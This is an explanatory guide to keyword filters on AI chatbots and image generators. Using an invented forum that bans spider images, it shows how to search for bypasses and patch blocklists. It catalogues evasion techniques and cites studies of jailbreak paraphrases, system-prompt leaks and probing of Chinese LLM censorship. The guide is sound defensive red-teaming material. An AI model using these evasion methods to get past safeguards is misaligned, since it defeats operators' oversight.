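# Patching a keyword-based content filter after adversarial search, and checking the patch with a fresh search

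## What a keyword filter does

A keyword filter is a program that blocks any text containing a word, phrase or pattern on a list, called the blocklist. Forums, online games and chat services, including Chinese ones, have screened messages this way for years, and companies that run AI chatbots and image generators now put the same kind of filter around their models.

People get past keyword filters with plurals, respellings, synonyms and descriptions. A bypass is a wording that passes the filter and still obtains the content the operator wants to stop. An adversarial search is a deliberate, recorded attempt by people or programs to find bypasses. A patch is a change the operator then makes to the filter to close the bypasses found, usually by adding words to the blocklist. A fresh search is a new adversarial search of the patched filter, made up of attempts that weren't used to make the patch.

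In this harmless, invented example, a forum for people afraid of spiders offers its members an image generator for avatars and greeting cards. The generator must never draw a spider. All figures about the forum are also invented. The forum's first filter, version 1, has four blocklist entries: "spider", "tarantula", "arachnid" and "black widow". It matches them as whole words and ignores case.

### From text to decision

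Suppose a member types "Draw a SPIDER!". The filter first normalises the text, which means rewriting it in a standard form so that trivial differences in typing do not matter. Version 1 only changes capitals to small letters, which gives "draw a spider!". The filter then compares this copy with the entries on the blocklist. The entry "spider" matches because the word appears in the copy with a space before it and an exclamation mark after it. The filter blocks the request, the member sees a refusal, and the image generator receives nothing. If no entry had matched, the generator would have received the member's original text.

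Products differ in how much they normalise. Discord's *Auto Moderation*, the documentation for the chat platform's message filter, describes all keywords as case-insensitive. The filter in *Denied words*, a help page for a chatbot builder, ignores both case and punctuation. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for programmers, lists a setting that ignores diacritics, so that "spïder" would match "spider". Two filters with the same keyword list will therefore differ slightly if only one has that setting on.

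### Four ways to match

The same entry can block different texts depending on the matching rule. Exact matching, in the strict sense, blocks a text only if the whole text equals the entry. Whole-word matching blocks a text if the entry appears anywhere in it as a separate word. Substring matching blocks a text if the entry appears anywhere in it, even inside a longer word. A regular expression is a pattern written in a formal notation. In the pattern `\bspiders?\b`, each `\b` marks the edge of a word and the question mark makes the "s" before it optional, so the pattern matches only "spider" and "spiders" as separate words.

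The table below shows what the four rules do with five requests when the only entry is "spider" (or, in the last column, that pattern). A perfect filter would block the first three requests and pass the other two, because spiderwort is a garden flower and the spider plant is a houseplant.

| Request | Exact | Whole word | Substring | Regular expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spider | block | block | block | block |
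| draw a spider | pass | block | block | block |
| draw two spiders | pass | pass | block | block |
| draw a spiderwort | pass | pass | block | pass |
| draw a spider plant | pass | block | block | block |

No column is correct in every row. The regular expression comes closest, with one mistake, but whoever wrote it had to think of the plural first.

Version 1 follows the whole-word column. It stops "draw a spider" but passes "draw two spiders", because "spider" is not a separate word in the second request. None of the other three entries matches either. The generator receives the request and draws two spiders, so this is a bypass, and a member could find it without meaning to evade the filter. According to the Barking Iguana blog post *Flash Card*, Amazon's filter has the same gap, so an entry for "competitor" misses "competitors".

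A matching rule's name may not show exactly what it does. The Amazon Web Services page *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* uses "exact match" for a filter that finds listed words inside longer prompts, which the table above calls whole-word matching. Products also define word boundaries differently. Google's whole-word rule requires word delimiters around the entry, while Discord's requires whitespace. Read literally, Discord's rule would let "spider!" through, since an exclamation mark is not whitespace. Testing a few sentences is therefore more reliable than going by the rule's name.

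Substring matching is appealing after a filter misses a plural, and several products offer it. In the example in Google Cloud's *Configure the assistant*, a substring rule for "Hello" rejects both "Hello world" and "Helloworld", while a word-boundary rule rejects only "Hello world". Discord lets the operator place an asterisk before or after each keyword to choose whether a word must start with the keyword, end with it or just contain it. On the spider forum, "spider*" would catch "spiders" but also block "spiderwort".

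### Before the model or after it

A filter can check a request before an AI model receives it, or the model's output before the user does. Many products do both. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the order for Bedrock, the service through which Amazon rents out AI models. The system checks the user's input first. If a filter blocks the input, the user gets a prepared message and the system discards the model's run. If the input passes, the model answers and the system checks the answer, which it can replace with the prepared message or, for sensitive information, mask in part. The customer pays only for the input check if the system blocks the request, but for both checks and the model's answer if it blocks the answer.

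A filter that blocks an output can also return part of it. In Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for running AI models, a blocked prompt returns an error and no text. If the filter blocks the model's answer instead, the platform reports the request as successful but cuts the answer off where the listed term appears.

The advantage of a keyword filter on the output is that it does not depend on how the user phrased the request. A chatbot that answers an elaborate riddle with the word "tarantula" has still written "tarantula". The spider forum cannot use one, because its generator produces a picture, which contains no words to compare with a list. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a safety benchmark for image generators, compares four filters that are divided in the usual way. A keyword filter and a trained text classifier check the prompt, and two trained image classifiers check the finished image. The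 keyword filter's dictionaries hold 1,082 entries, of which 840 belong to the categories for political figures, logos and cartoon characters. Most of the other categories, including weapons and bloody scenes, have about 20 words each. Names are easy to list, but a prompt can describe a bloody scene without using any of the listed words.

So version 1 stands on the request, and everything depends on the words the member chose.

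### Two kinds of error

A filter can miss a bypass, as version 1 does with the plural. It can also over-block, which means blocking a harmless text, as version 1 does with the spider plant.

In a well-known case of over-blocking in late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the behaviour to a hard-coded filter on the model's output and listed five other names with the same effect. At least one belonged to a man who had threatened to sue OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for defamation over false statements by the chatbot. OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. Many people share the name, and a teacher with a David Mayer in class could not have used ChatGPT to sort the register. The prompt engineer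 Riley Goodside then showed that an image containing the name in faint lettering would stop a session, so a stranger could use the filter to interrupt someone else's work.

Participants in *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of moderation tools against ableist abuse on social media, described word filters that hid harmless comments and let hateful ones through. One man found that a preset filter on the streaming site Twitch removed words he did not consider offensive. A woman had entered keywords from a comment that a pornographic account posted repeatedly, but the account continued to comment. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that word lists have suppressed harmless writing by sex educators, among others.

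Reducing one error often increases the other. If the forum switches from matching whole words to matching substrings, the filter catches "spiders" but also blocks requests for spiderwort, a houseplant. The regular expression in the table, however, catches the plural without blocking any more innocent requests. How much over-blocking is tolerable depends on how each mistake affects people. On this forum, having a houseplant request refused is a nuisance, while seeing an unexpected spider may give a member a bad evening.

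The operator can expect to hear about over-blocking but may hear nothing about bypasses. A gardener who is refused a houseplant has a reason to complain, while someone who wanted a spider and got one does not. The operator therefore has a practical reason to search for bypasses.

### Why operators still use word lists

Word lists are still used despite these failings, even though trained classifiers and language models can now judge the meaning of a text. In August 2026 the software company OutSystems added word and phrase filters to its tools for AI agents, in the same release as topic filters that evaluate meaning (OutSystems, *New agent guardrail policies*, 2026).

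The large cloud companies all offer custom blocklists:

- AWS accepts up to 10,000 entries of at most three words each, on prompts and on responses, and lets the customer choose between blocking a match and merely recording it.
- Microsoft accepts up to 10,000 terms in one list for Foundry, each either an exact match or a regular expression, and the customer can apply a list to prompts or to the model's answers.
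- Google Cloud's *Guardrails*, a guide to its tool for building chat agents, offers a choice of "whole words", "any mention" (a substring match) or a regular expression, on the user's input, the agent's response or both.

Microsoft's documentation for its moderation service, Azure AI Content Safety, describes the standard AI classifiers as sufficient for most needs and recommends lists as a supplement for terms specific to a customer's own use. A ban on drawing spiders is a very specific need of this kind.

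Keyword filters are attractive partly because of their price. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* for its European cloud lists word filters as free and a content filter based on machine learning at about €0.26 per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each. If the forum's members sent a million short requests a month, checking them with the content filter would cost about €259. Many operators could afford that, so price alone does not decide which filter to use.

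The difference in speed is larger. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) writes the time a user waits for a filtered answer as a sum:

$$L = T_{\text{pf}} + T_{\text{llm}} + T_{\text{rf}} + 2T_{\text{net}}$$

The first three terms are the time for the prompt filter, the language model and the response filter. The last is the network delay for each filter that runs as an external service. The terms add up because each stage waits for the one before it. For guard models (AI models trained to screen text), the paper cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn. PromptGate, a small vendor, says in its *Keyword Blocklist* documentation that checking a typical input against 100 words takes about 10 microseconds. On those figures, the fastest guard model takes about 400 times as long.

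Using a general-purpose language model as the filter can be slower still. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) examines AI assistants for security monitoring. In that study, a request that passed every check needed three model calls in a row and took 10 to 15 seconds, while a request blocked at the first check took about half a second. The study also describes a gate that uses regular expressions and normalisation and makes no model call. A word list can similarly handle the easy cases so that a slower filter doesn't have to process them.

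Word lists are also predictable, since the same text checked against the same list always gives the same result. Cloudera's *Guardrail categories* calls its pattern-based filters deterministic, while AWS's *Create your guardrail* describes its machine-learning filter for personal information as probabilistic and dependent on context. AWS also updates the models behind its filters automatically, so a sentence blocked one month may pass the next without any action by the customer, and it advises customers to keep testing. Lists maintained by a vendor can change in the same way, as AWS's continually updated profanity list does, but an operator's own list changes only when the operator edits it.

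When a word list blocks something, anyone can look up the word that triggered it. Microsoft's service returns the matched entry and its position in the text. PromptGate prints the matched word in the error message, which helps with debugging, but warns that this leaks the contents of the list. On the spider forum, such a message would show a frustrated member which word to replace.

Finally, an operator can change a word list in minutes, without training a model or writing a program. Microsoft says a new term takes effect in about five minutes. Laypeople can edit a list too, though it may not be their best tool. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), 37 non-programmers built personal moderation filters by labelling examples, writing rules and instructing a language model. The instructed model performed best, but which method participants preferred to start with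 depended on the context, and some ended up giving the model rule-like instructions.

Those participants had trouble refining an existing filter with every method. With word lists, the trouble is upkeep. In *Ignorance is Not Bliss*, one woman described her word filters as laborious because she was "constantly updating" them with new variations.

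## Searching for words that get past the filter

A member who wants a spider from the forum's generator needs only one wording that avoids version 1's four entries, and there are many. The operator should know how these wordings differ before looking for them, because testers who think only of misspellings will miss the other kinds.

### Five kinds of bypass

The table sorts some requests that pass version 1 by what they change.

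| Kind | Requests that pass version 1 | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and spacing | "draw a sp1der", "draw a s p i d e r" | the characters |
| Word form | "draw two spiders", "draw a spiderling" | the ending of the word |
| Synonym | "draw an orb-weaver", "draw a huntsman" | the name |
| Description | "draw the eight-legged animal that spins webs" | the name disappears |
| Another language | "draw an araignée", "draw a Spinne" | the language of the name |

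English has few true synonyms for "spider", so the third row uses the names of particular kinds of spider. The ban covers them too, since a picture of an orb-weaver is a picture of a spider.

A single request can combine several kinds. "Draw two arañ4s" switches to Spanish, adds a plural and swaps a letter for a digit. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme for coded language on social media that allows for such overlaps, with 11 classes and 33 subclasses. Some of those classes, such as emoji and ciphers, have no row in the table. The spider emoji also passes version 1, and the forum can file it under "another language" if somebody thinks to try it.

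A longer list of the kinds of coded language seems to help. Firoozfar and colleagues asked three language models to find coded language in 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, with and without such a list in the instructions. GPT-5.4 classified 78.5% of the posts correctly with no list and 84.3% with the full list. With two older, narrower lists, it did slightly worse than with none. Recognising coded language is a different task from inventing it, but testers with a short list in mind may likewise fail to look beyond it.

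Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, use a coarser division into changes to characters, words and whole sentences. They point out that existing defences usually protect one of these levels and may do badly at the others. The earlier results they collect are for trained classifiers, so the problem is not limited to word lists. Look-alike and invisible characters cut one hate-speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%, and another classifier missed 90.7% of attack texts written by a language model.

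### How many ways there are to spell "spider"

Misspellings are extremely numerous, but they are also the easiest kind to deal with. Suppose a searcher can write the "s" in three ways (s, 5 or $), the "i" in four (i, 1, ! or l) and the "e" in three (e, 3 or €). The "p", "d" and "r" have two options each, the ordinary letter and a look-alike from another alphabet. The searcher can also put a full stop in any of the five gaps between the letters, or leave the gap empty. The number of spellings, first without and then with the full stops, is:

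$$3 \times 2 \times 4 \times 2 \times 3 \times 2 = 288$$

$$288 \times 2^5 = 9{,}216$$

One of the 9,216 spellings is the ordinary word. AWS and Microsoft both limit a blocklist to 10,000 entries, so listing every spelling would nearly fill one. "Spiders" has one more letter and one more gap, which gives it 55,296 spellings. If the searcher can put a full stop, a hyphen, a space or nothing in each gap, the singular has 294,912 spellings.

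Listing every spelling is unnecessary if normalisation also turns 5 and $ into "s", the characters 1, ! and l into "i", and so on, and removes the separators. All 9,216 spellings then become "spider", so a single entry blocks them. The filter's entries must go through the same steps, so "black widow" becomes "biackwidow". However, removing every space can create false matches. The harmless phrase "the wasp I derived from a photo" now contains "spider", which runs from the end of "wasp" into "derived".

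Normalisation doesn't catch synonyms or descriptions. It turns "orb-weaver" into "orbweaver", which matches no entry, and "the eight-legged animal that spins webs" doesn't contain the blocked word in any spelling. Multiplying options also doesn't give the number of possible descriptions, because a description has no fixed slots to fill.

### Algospeak: a search by a whole public

Social media users carry out this kind of search on a very large scale without planning to. They use respellings, code words and emoji, known as algospeak, to try to hide what they are writing about from automated moderation. Each post tests a wording, and other users copy the ones that seem to work. Nobody records the attempts or limits how many are made.

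In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) measured one such search. In 2012 Instagram restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders. The researchers studied 17 of the restricted tags and identified 672 variant spellings of them in 2.4 million posts from 2011 to 2014. About half of the posts contained a variant and none of the original tags.

The variants also moved further from the originals over time. The study measures this by edit distance, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into another. "Spyder" is at distance 1 from "spider", and "spydr" is at distance 2. Variants at distances 3 and 4 became much more common over the period. Newcomers to the community were the most likely to use these distant forms, so the search did not depend on a few veterans who might have tired of it.

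Stewart and colleagues found no comparable growth in variants on Twitter, which had no such ban. The restriction is therefore a likely cause, although the two sites differ in other ways. The count of 672 variants may also leave out some that users found, because the researchers searched with patterns built from the original tags, which would not match an entirely new word or a description.

An operator can't run a search as large as the public's, but a small search can still find the wordings that members are most likely to discover. The operator can also keep a record of its own search, which it can't do for the public's search.

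### Deciding what counts as a bypass

The forum's search begins with a written definition of the forbidden content. Cartoon spiders, toy spiders and small spiders in the background count, but empty webs, scorpions and crabs do not. The operator rules on borderline cases, such as harvestmen (long-legged relatives of spiders), before anyone submits a wording. Otherwise, a tester who has spent an hour on a description will be tempted to count whatever it produces as forbidden content.

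A bypass must pass the filter and produce the forbidden content. The judge is the person or program that decides whether the second condition is met. "Draw a huntsman" meets the first condition, but the generator may draw a man with a hunting horn, in which case the filter has missed nothing. Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) set the same two conditions in *SneakyPrompt*, a study of filters on image generators. They objected that earlier attack methods, designed for text classifiers, often got past a filter but lost the meaning of the picture.

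On the spider forum, the judge should see the picture without the wording, because someone who has just read "eight-legged animal" is more likely to see a spider in a dark smudge.

The two conditions often conflict, because heavily disguising a word may hide its meaning from the intended reader as well as from the filter. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tested this with 20 sentences of Covid-19 misinformation. They altered each sentence in seven ways and at five strengths, which gave 700 versions. Seven language models then judged whether a sentence contained misinformation in one experiment, and tried to recover the original words in the other.

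Results for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which the paper treats as representative, show the trade-off:

- With code words, about 2.7 replacements per sentence were enough for half of the sentences to escape detection. But after a single replacement the model could recover the original word in only 40% of cases.
- With paraphrases, the same loss of detection took about 4.4 replacements.
- With misspellings, the model still detected over 80% of the sentences at the highest strength, and it could still read most of the altered words.

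The detectors in that study were language models, and a word list has a different weakness. Changing a single letter is enough to get a word past version 1, and the altered word stays readable. Misspelling therefore has almost no drawback for someone evading a list without normalisation. A code word or a vague description has a larger drawback, because the generator may not produce what the person intended.

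### Where the candidates come from

A try is one wording that a tester submits to the filter during a search. The forum gets its tries from four sources, and each tends to produce different kinds of bypass.

Searching with a thesaurus takes the least effort. It supplies spider names such as "orb-weaver" and "redback" within minutes, and a dictionary adds translations, but neither will turn up indirect descriptions such as "the animal that frightened Miss Muffet".

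A language model can write such wordings in bulk. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, used one to test a filter made of eight regular expressions and meant to stop attacks on chatbots. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote five paraphrases of each of 60 attack templates, 300 in all, after being told to keep the intent and avoid the original's trigger words. The table shows how many the filter blocked. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to drop its rules, and a system-prompt leak reveals the hidden instructions the operator gave the model.

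| Attacks | Originals blocked | Paraphrases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 of 60 (10%) | 5 of 300 (2%) |
| Jailbreaks | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| System-prompt leaks | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |

The filter was weak to begin with. It blocked only a fifth of the original jailbreak templates and none of the other 32 templates, which belonged to three kinds of attack it did not address.

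The overall fall from 10% to 2% is unlikely to be due to chance. Maiorano gives a p-value of 0.004, meaning that a difference this large would arise about four times in a thousand if paraphrasing had no effect. But the calculation treats the 300 paraphrases as independent when they come in groups of five from the same template, so the real evidence is somewhat weaker. The instruction to avoid trigger words also makes a fall unsurprising. The experiment is best read as a measure of how well a pattern list works against a writer who knows roughly which words to leave out, as many people who want to get past a filter do.

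The block rates also cover only the first condition of a bypass. Maiorano checked by hand whether the paraphrases kept the attack's intent for only 15 of the 300. All the paraphrases came from one model and one set of instructions. A forum that relied on a single model for its tries would probably get many similar sentences.

Human testers are slower, but they can work out which part of a request triggers the filter. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues did this with five Chinese chat services (Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen) in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 politically sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. In March 2025, they sent all 240 versions to each service five times. The study appeared in 2026 at NDSS, a computer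 security conference.

All five services could block a question on arrival or cut off an answer. Blocks on arrival were very consistent, and in four of the services a question blocked in any run was blocked in all five. Blocks on answers varied far more because the model's wording changed from run to run. Of the 349 queries whose answer was blocked at least once, only 29 had it blocked in all five runs.

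To find what had triggered the blocks on arrival, the researchers then took the sensitive terms from each blocked question and submitted them without the rest of the sentence, individually and in every combination. Every question blocked on arrival contained at least one combination that triggered the filter on its own. This is consistent with a keyword filter, although the researchers could observe the services only from outside.

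The same procedure works on the spider forum. If version 1 blocks "draw a black widow on a birthday card", a tester can submit "black", "widow", "birthday card" and "black widow" separately. The filter blocks only "black widow", so the tester knows to change only those two words.

Ablove and colleagues changed the terms that mattered and eventually got all 41 of the questions blocked on arrival past the filters. They also got relevant answers to all 197 questions whose answers the services had blocked. No block held against patient people with expert help, but these figures count questions rather than attempts, so they don't show how long an ordinary user would have needed.

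The study also supports giving other languages a row in the table of bypasses. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions on arrival whether they were written in simplified or traditional Chinese, but blocked a largely different set in English. The forum's testers should therefore try every language the generator understands, including those that few members speak.

The last source of these words is the forum's record of requests. Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, collected about two million chat messages from four games on Roblox, a gaming platform with many young users. They read 12,612 messages from 94 people whose earlier messages the filter had masked. These people then respelled the blocked word, reworded the sentence or split it over several lines. Some tested one variant after another and commented on the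 results.

The requests that follow a refusal are therefore a good place to look for new words. If the filter refuses "a spider in a top hat" and the member asks for "an orb-weaver in a top hat" a minute later, the operator has "orb-weaver" as a new candidate. Other follow-up requests will come from members who wanted a spider plant, so someone has to read them. The 94 Roblox users were not typical, because the researchers chose people with at least seven masked messages. Their behaviour shows what persistent users do after a block, but not how many users persist.

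### Random sampling and guided search

The operator can choose each try from the available sources by random sampling, which ignores earlier results, or by a guided search, in which the result of one try influences the choice of the next. For example, a tester who gets "orb-weaver" past the filter and then tries "golden orb-weaver" is guiding the search.

Guiding the search can save many tries. Yang and colleagues built an early automated example, SneakyPrompt, in 2023. It replaces the blocked words in a request with other strings, submits the result and scores it on both conditions of a bypass. It then uses reinforcement learning to adjust its choices according to the scores, favouring replacements like those that scored well. The researchers demonstrated part of this harmlessly, with filters that banned cats and dogs.

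The main comparison used the image generator Stable Diffusion with its original filter, which compares the finished picture with 17 banned concepts. A brute-force search, which gave every replacement the same chance of being chosen, needed about 1,094 queries on average to find a bypass, while the guided search needed about 10. Against a filter that matched keywords in the request, the guided search needed about two.

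Guided search finds a bypass faster, so attackers are likely to use it, but it is less suitable for measuring a filter. After a success, it tries close variants of the input that worked, and many of those succeed for the same reason. Thirty successes might therefore represent one gap in the list. The success rate depends on how well the searcher followed up as well as how many gaps there were.

The results of a random sample are easier to interpret. If 15% of the tries succeed, another try from the same sources has about a 15% chance of getting past the same filter. This rate applies only to those sources, and a determined person with a guided method will do better. The forum uses random sampling for its main search and logs any guided tries separately. Guided searches become important again after the filter is patched, because a searcher can then tune them to the patch.

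### The budget, the log and the result

The operator sets the budget at 400 tries before the search begins. Without a fixed number, people tend to stop when they are bored or just after a good find, and the success rate then depends partly on when they stopped. The source of each try is chosen by lot. The testers see no results until the end, so that they don't respond to one success by copying it repeatedly.

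Every try goes into the log, including the failures. Five lines might look like this:

| Try | Source | Wording | Filter | Judge | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | human tester | two spiders on a leaf | pass | spider | yes |
| 32 | thesaurus | a huntsman by a fire | pass | no spider | no |
| 33 | language model | a tarantula in a top hat | block: "tarantula" | none | no |
| 34 | user log | an orb-weaver in a top hat | pass | spider | yes |
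| 35 | thesaurus | an orb-weaver on a gate | pass | spider | yes |

The log should also include the date and the versions of the filter and the generator, since a change to either can alter the result.

The fourth column names the blocklist entry that matched, because a request can fail for reasons unrelated to the blocklist. Maiorano describes two such errors in earlier drafts of the paraphrase test. The scoring program counted any reply containing "I'm sorry" as a refusal, although one test server used those words in its standard reply to harmless requests. The program also sent requests so quickly that most were rejected under a limit of five per second, and it scored those as blocked. Two of the server set-ups appeared to stop at least 98% of the attacks. When the program sent requests more slowly, one stopped none of the original attacks and the other stopped 10%. On the spider forum,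 a request that times out does not count as a block, and the tester should submit it again.

Repeats such as the second orb-weaver should stay in the log, because the number of times a phrasing turns up gives some indication of how thorough the search has been. A repeat can also produce a different result. Version 1 gives the same answer to the same text every time, but the generator draws a new picture for each request, so the next "huntsman" may have eight legs. When Yang and colleagues reused successful prompts, all of them worked again on the keyword filter, while about 69% did on Stable Diffusion's original filter, which checks the picture.

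In the forum's search, version 1 blocks 260 of the 400 tries and passes 140. The judge finds a spider in 60 of the 140 resulting pictures, so the success rate is 60 out of 400, or 15%. An operator who skipped the second condition would have reported 35% and gone on to block dozens of wordings that never produced a spider.

The 60 successes come from 25 distinct phrasings, which the operator now has to block. A phrasing is the part of the request that stands for the spider, so tries 34 and 35 share one. Thirteen phrasings appeared more than once and account for 48 of the successes. The other 12 appeared once each, which suggests that the search missed some others.

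## Adding the found words to the blocklist

The operator has 25 phrasings that get a spider past version 1 to turn into rules. For "orb-weaver", the operator can add the phrase as the tester typed it, write a pattern that covers its variants, make the filter clean up each request before matching, or block a whole group of spider words at once. The wider rules also block phrasings that the search missed, but they tend to stop more innocent requests.

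| Form of patch | Example | Unseen bypasses it also closes | Innocent requests it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal phrase | "orb-weaver" | the same phrase in other sentences | few, if the phrase has only one meaning |
| Pattern | `\borb[- ]?weavers?\b` | "orb weaver", "orbweavers" | few with word edges, many without |
| Normalisation | read 1 as "i" and 4 as "a" | respellings of every entry | chance matches |
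| Group of words | every spider name in a field guide | names that nobody tried | those using a name's second meaning, such as "recluse" |

### Literal phrases

A literal entry stops every request that contains the exact phrase, so "orb-weaver" is blocked whether the request mentions the top hat, the gate or any other setting. The operator can easily foresee the side effects by searching old requests for the phrase and seeing what people meant by it. However, variants such as "two orb-weavers" and the unhyphenated "an orb weaver" still get through.

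*How We Discovered Google’s Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements*, the methods page of an investigation by the technology news outlet The Markup, describes tests of the portal where advertisers look for YouTube videos to advertise on. Google had blocked 17 multi-word phrases on the reporters' list, but the reporters got 13 of them through by removing the spaces. Google later blocked 13 run-together spellings too, such as "muslimfashion". This was another literal patch, and it covered only the variant the reporters had tried.

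### Patterns and the Scunthorpe problem

In the table's pattern, `[- ]?` stands for an optional hyphen or space. Together with the optional "s", it lets one entry cover six spellings of "orb-weaver", most of which no tester has submitted.

A shorter pattern catches more words. The stem "arachn", matched anywhere in a word, would block "arachnids" and the French "arachnide", but also "arachnophobia", which must be one of the most common words on a forum for people afraid of spiders.

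This kind of over-blocking is called the Scunthorpe problem. In April 1996 the internet provider AOL stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts, because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity. In 2004 Hotmail refused a man named Cockburn an address in his own name. It first advised him to write the name with a zero, which would bypass the filter.

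A hasty patch can easily block harmless text. In February 2018 Google's shopping search showed weapons that its policies banned. Google's fix also blocked searches for glue guns, the band Guns N' Roses and Burgundy wine, which has "gun" in its name. Overblocking is still a problem. In October 2026 the games publisher Chaosium gave it as a main reason for renaming one of the gods in its Cthulhu products.

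One remedy is a list of exceptions. The New Zealand town of Whakatāne added its own name to such a list in 2008, after the filter on its free wireless service blocked the name because the first syllable sounded like a swear word. The spider forum could make exceptions for "spider plant" and "spider monkey". The filter should then ignore only those phrases and still check the rest of the request. If it allowed any request containing an exception, "a spider plant with a spider on it" would get through.

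Requiring word edges prevents most Scunthorpe cases but leaves other gaps. In *Watched words tricks*, a discussion among administrators who use the forum software Discourse, one administrator reports that underscores defeat the `\b` marker. The marker treats an underscore as part of the word, so "\_spider\_" would pass, and Discourse would then display the word in italics without the underscores. Putting two spaces between the words of a two-word entry also got past the filter, because the software removed the extra space after the check. A filter should therefore check the text as the reader or the image generator will receive it.

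Another administrator in the discussion had seen education projects try fuzzy matching, which accepts near misses of a listed word, and said it caused all kinds of problems for legitimate users. If the spider forum's filter also matched words with one letter changed, the entry "spider" would catch "spyder" but also "slider".

### Normalising before matching

One new normalisation step can improve every entry. A filter that replaces digits with letters to catch "sp1der" also catches "t4rantula", a spelling nobody has tried.

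An early large-scale test of this repair used Perspective, a Google model that scores a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. Inserting one full stop in the word "idiots" had lowered a comment's score from 0.90 to 0.15. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, put a deobfuscation filter in front of the model. The filter searches each comment for approximate matches to a list of plainly spelled target words, allowing for look-alike characters, inserted punctuation and repeated letters. It replaces each match with the plain word before Perspective scores the comment.

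For the test, a program disguised the toxic words in 24 comments, making 1,000 light and 1,000 heavy variants of each. Without the filter, the average score fell below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments with light disguises and 22 with heavy ones. With the filter, the average stayed within 0.03 of the original score for 21 comments with light disguises and 20 with heavy ones, but processing took about twice as long.

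The test was easy for the filter, though, because it used only the three kinds of disguise that the filter can undo, and the target words came from the same 24 comments. The filter can't undo the disguise of an insult that is missing from the list. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano also left swapped letters, as in "spidre", for later work.

Removing negated phrases before scoring can reduce false alarms. Perspective gave a score of 0.86 to a sentence saying that some voters were "NOT idiots", but only 0.25 after a filter removed the negated insult. A word list that includes "spiders" would likewise wrongly block "a garden without spiders". The forum could delete "without spiders" before matching, but it should then send the shortened request to the generator, which might draw spiders if given the original.

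Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, will close the service on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says that demand for a separate tool has fallen as AI has advanced. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026), a system for detecting toxic messages in game chat, still uses normalisation, turning digits and symbols back into letters before it analyses a message.

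*Baszta* (2026), a study of a safety classifier for Polish, measures the share of the classifier's predictions that change when someone disguises the text. Normalisation cut that share from 7.1% to 2.4% for digits in place of letters, from 10.0% to 2.4% for inserted spaces, and from 5.5% to zero for look-alike letters. As in 2018, the researchers were undoing changes they had made themselves.

In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) cleaned up disguised text before giving it to programs that detect AI writing. The clean-up exactly restored 97% of the documents disguised with invisible characters, but none of those disguised with synonyms. For look-alike characters, their own table of 47 pairs reversed 61.8% of the substitutions, while the full list published with the Unicode standard reversed 98.0%. Yet the full list did not restore detection, and it raised false alarms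 on ordinary human writing for four of the nine detectors, while the short table did so for none. An operator who adds substitutions should therefore test the filter on innocent text after each addition, as with new words.

### Groups of related words

To block spider names that nobody has tried, the operator has to add more names than the search found. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compiled lists of related words for animals in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They were studying whether one language model can pass on a fondness for bears, say, to another through text that never mentions bears, so they had to remove every mention. Their list for bears has 22 words, including "bruin", "cub", "grizzly" and "teddy". They matched whole words, because matching "cat" as a substring would also have removed "category" and "scatter", and they added a separate rule for words such as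 "bearish". They also removed text that named any other animal on a list of 98 or used a general word such as "creature".

Some references still got through. A larger language model checked samples of the text that had passed and found the target animal in 0.29% of them, compared with 0.09% in text from models whose teacher had no favourite animal. Tang and colleagues point out that a text can describe an animal without naming it. Nobody was trying to get past this list, but a member who wants a spider will look for such descriptions on purpose.

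The researchers screened their source documents with a list of 238 words, which rejected 3,126 documents while they collected 20,000. The words for bears included "den" and "hibernate", which are also used about people's homes and computers. Wrongly rejecting a document mattered little to the researchers because they could take the next one, but on a forum, each wrong rejection blocks somebody's post.

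A group can also include words that are associated with spiders but don't name them. "Eight-legged" would stop the description "the eight-legged animal that spins webs", which no list of names can stop. It would also stop a cartoon of an eight-legged octopus. "Web" would also stop a logo for a web shop and a picture of an empty web, which the forum's definition allows.

### Measuring over-blocking

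The operator can measure these side effects before the patch goes live by running the old and new filters on the same sample of ordinary requests and reading the requests that only the new one blocks. The search log is unsuitable as a sample because it consists of attempts to get a spider. The sample should cover several weeks, because requests for webs are unusually common in late October, around Halloween. If the product can record matches without blocking them, as Amazon's can, the operator can also test the patch on live requests.

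The requests should stay exactly as members typed them. Shill and Nandi set their detectors to flag 1% of clean human writing. When they inserted invisible characters into the same kind of writing, some detectors flagged nearly all of it. Innocent people also paste text with odd characters, so tidying the sample would hide these false positives.

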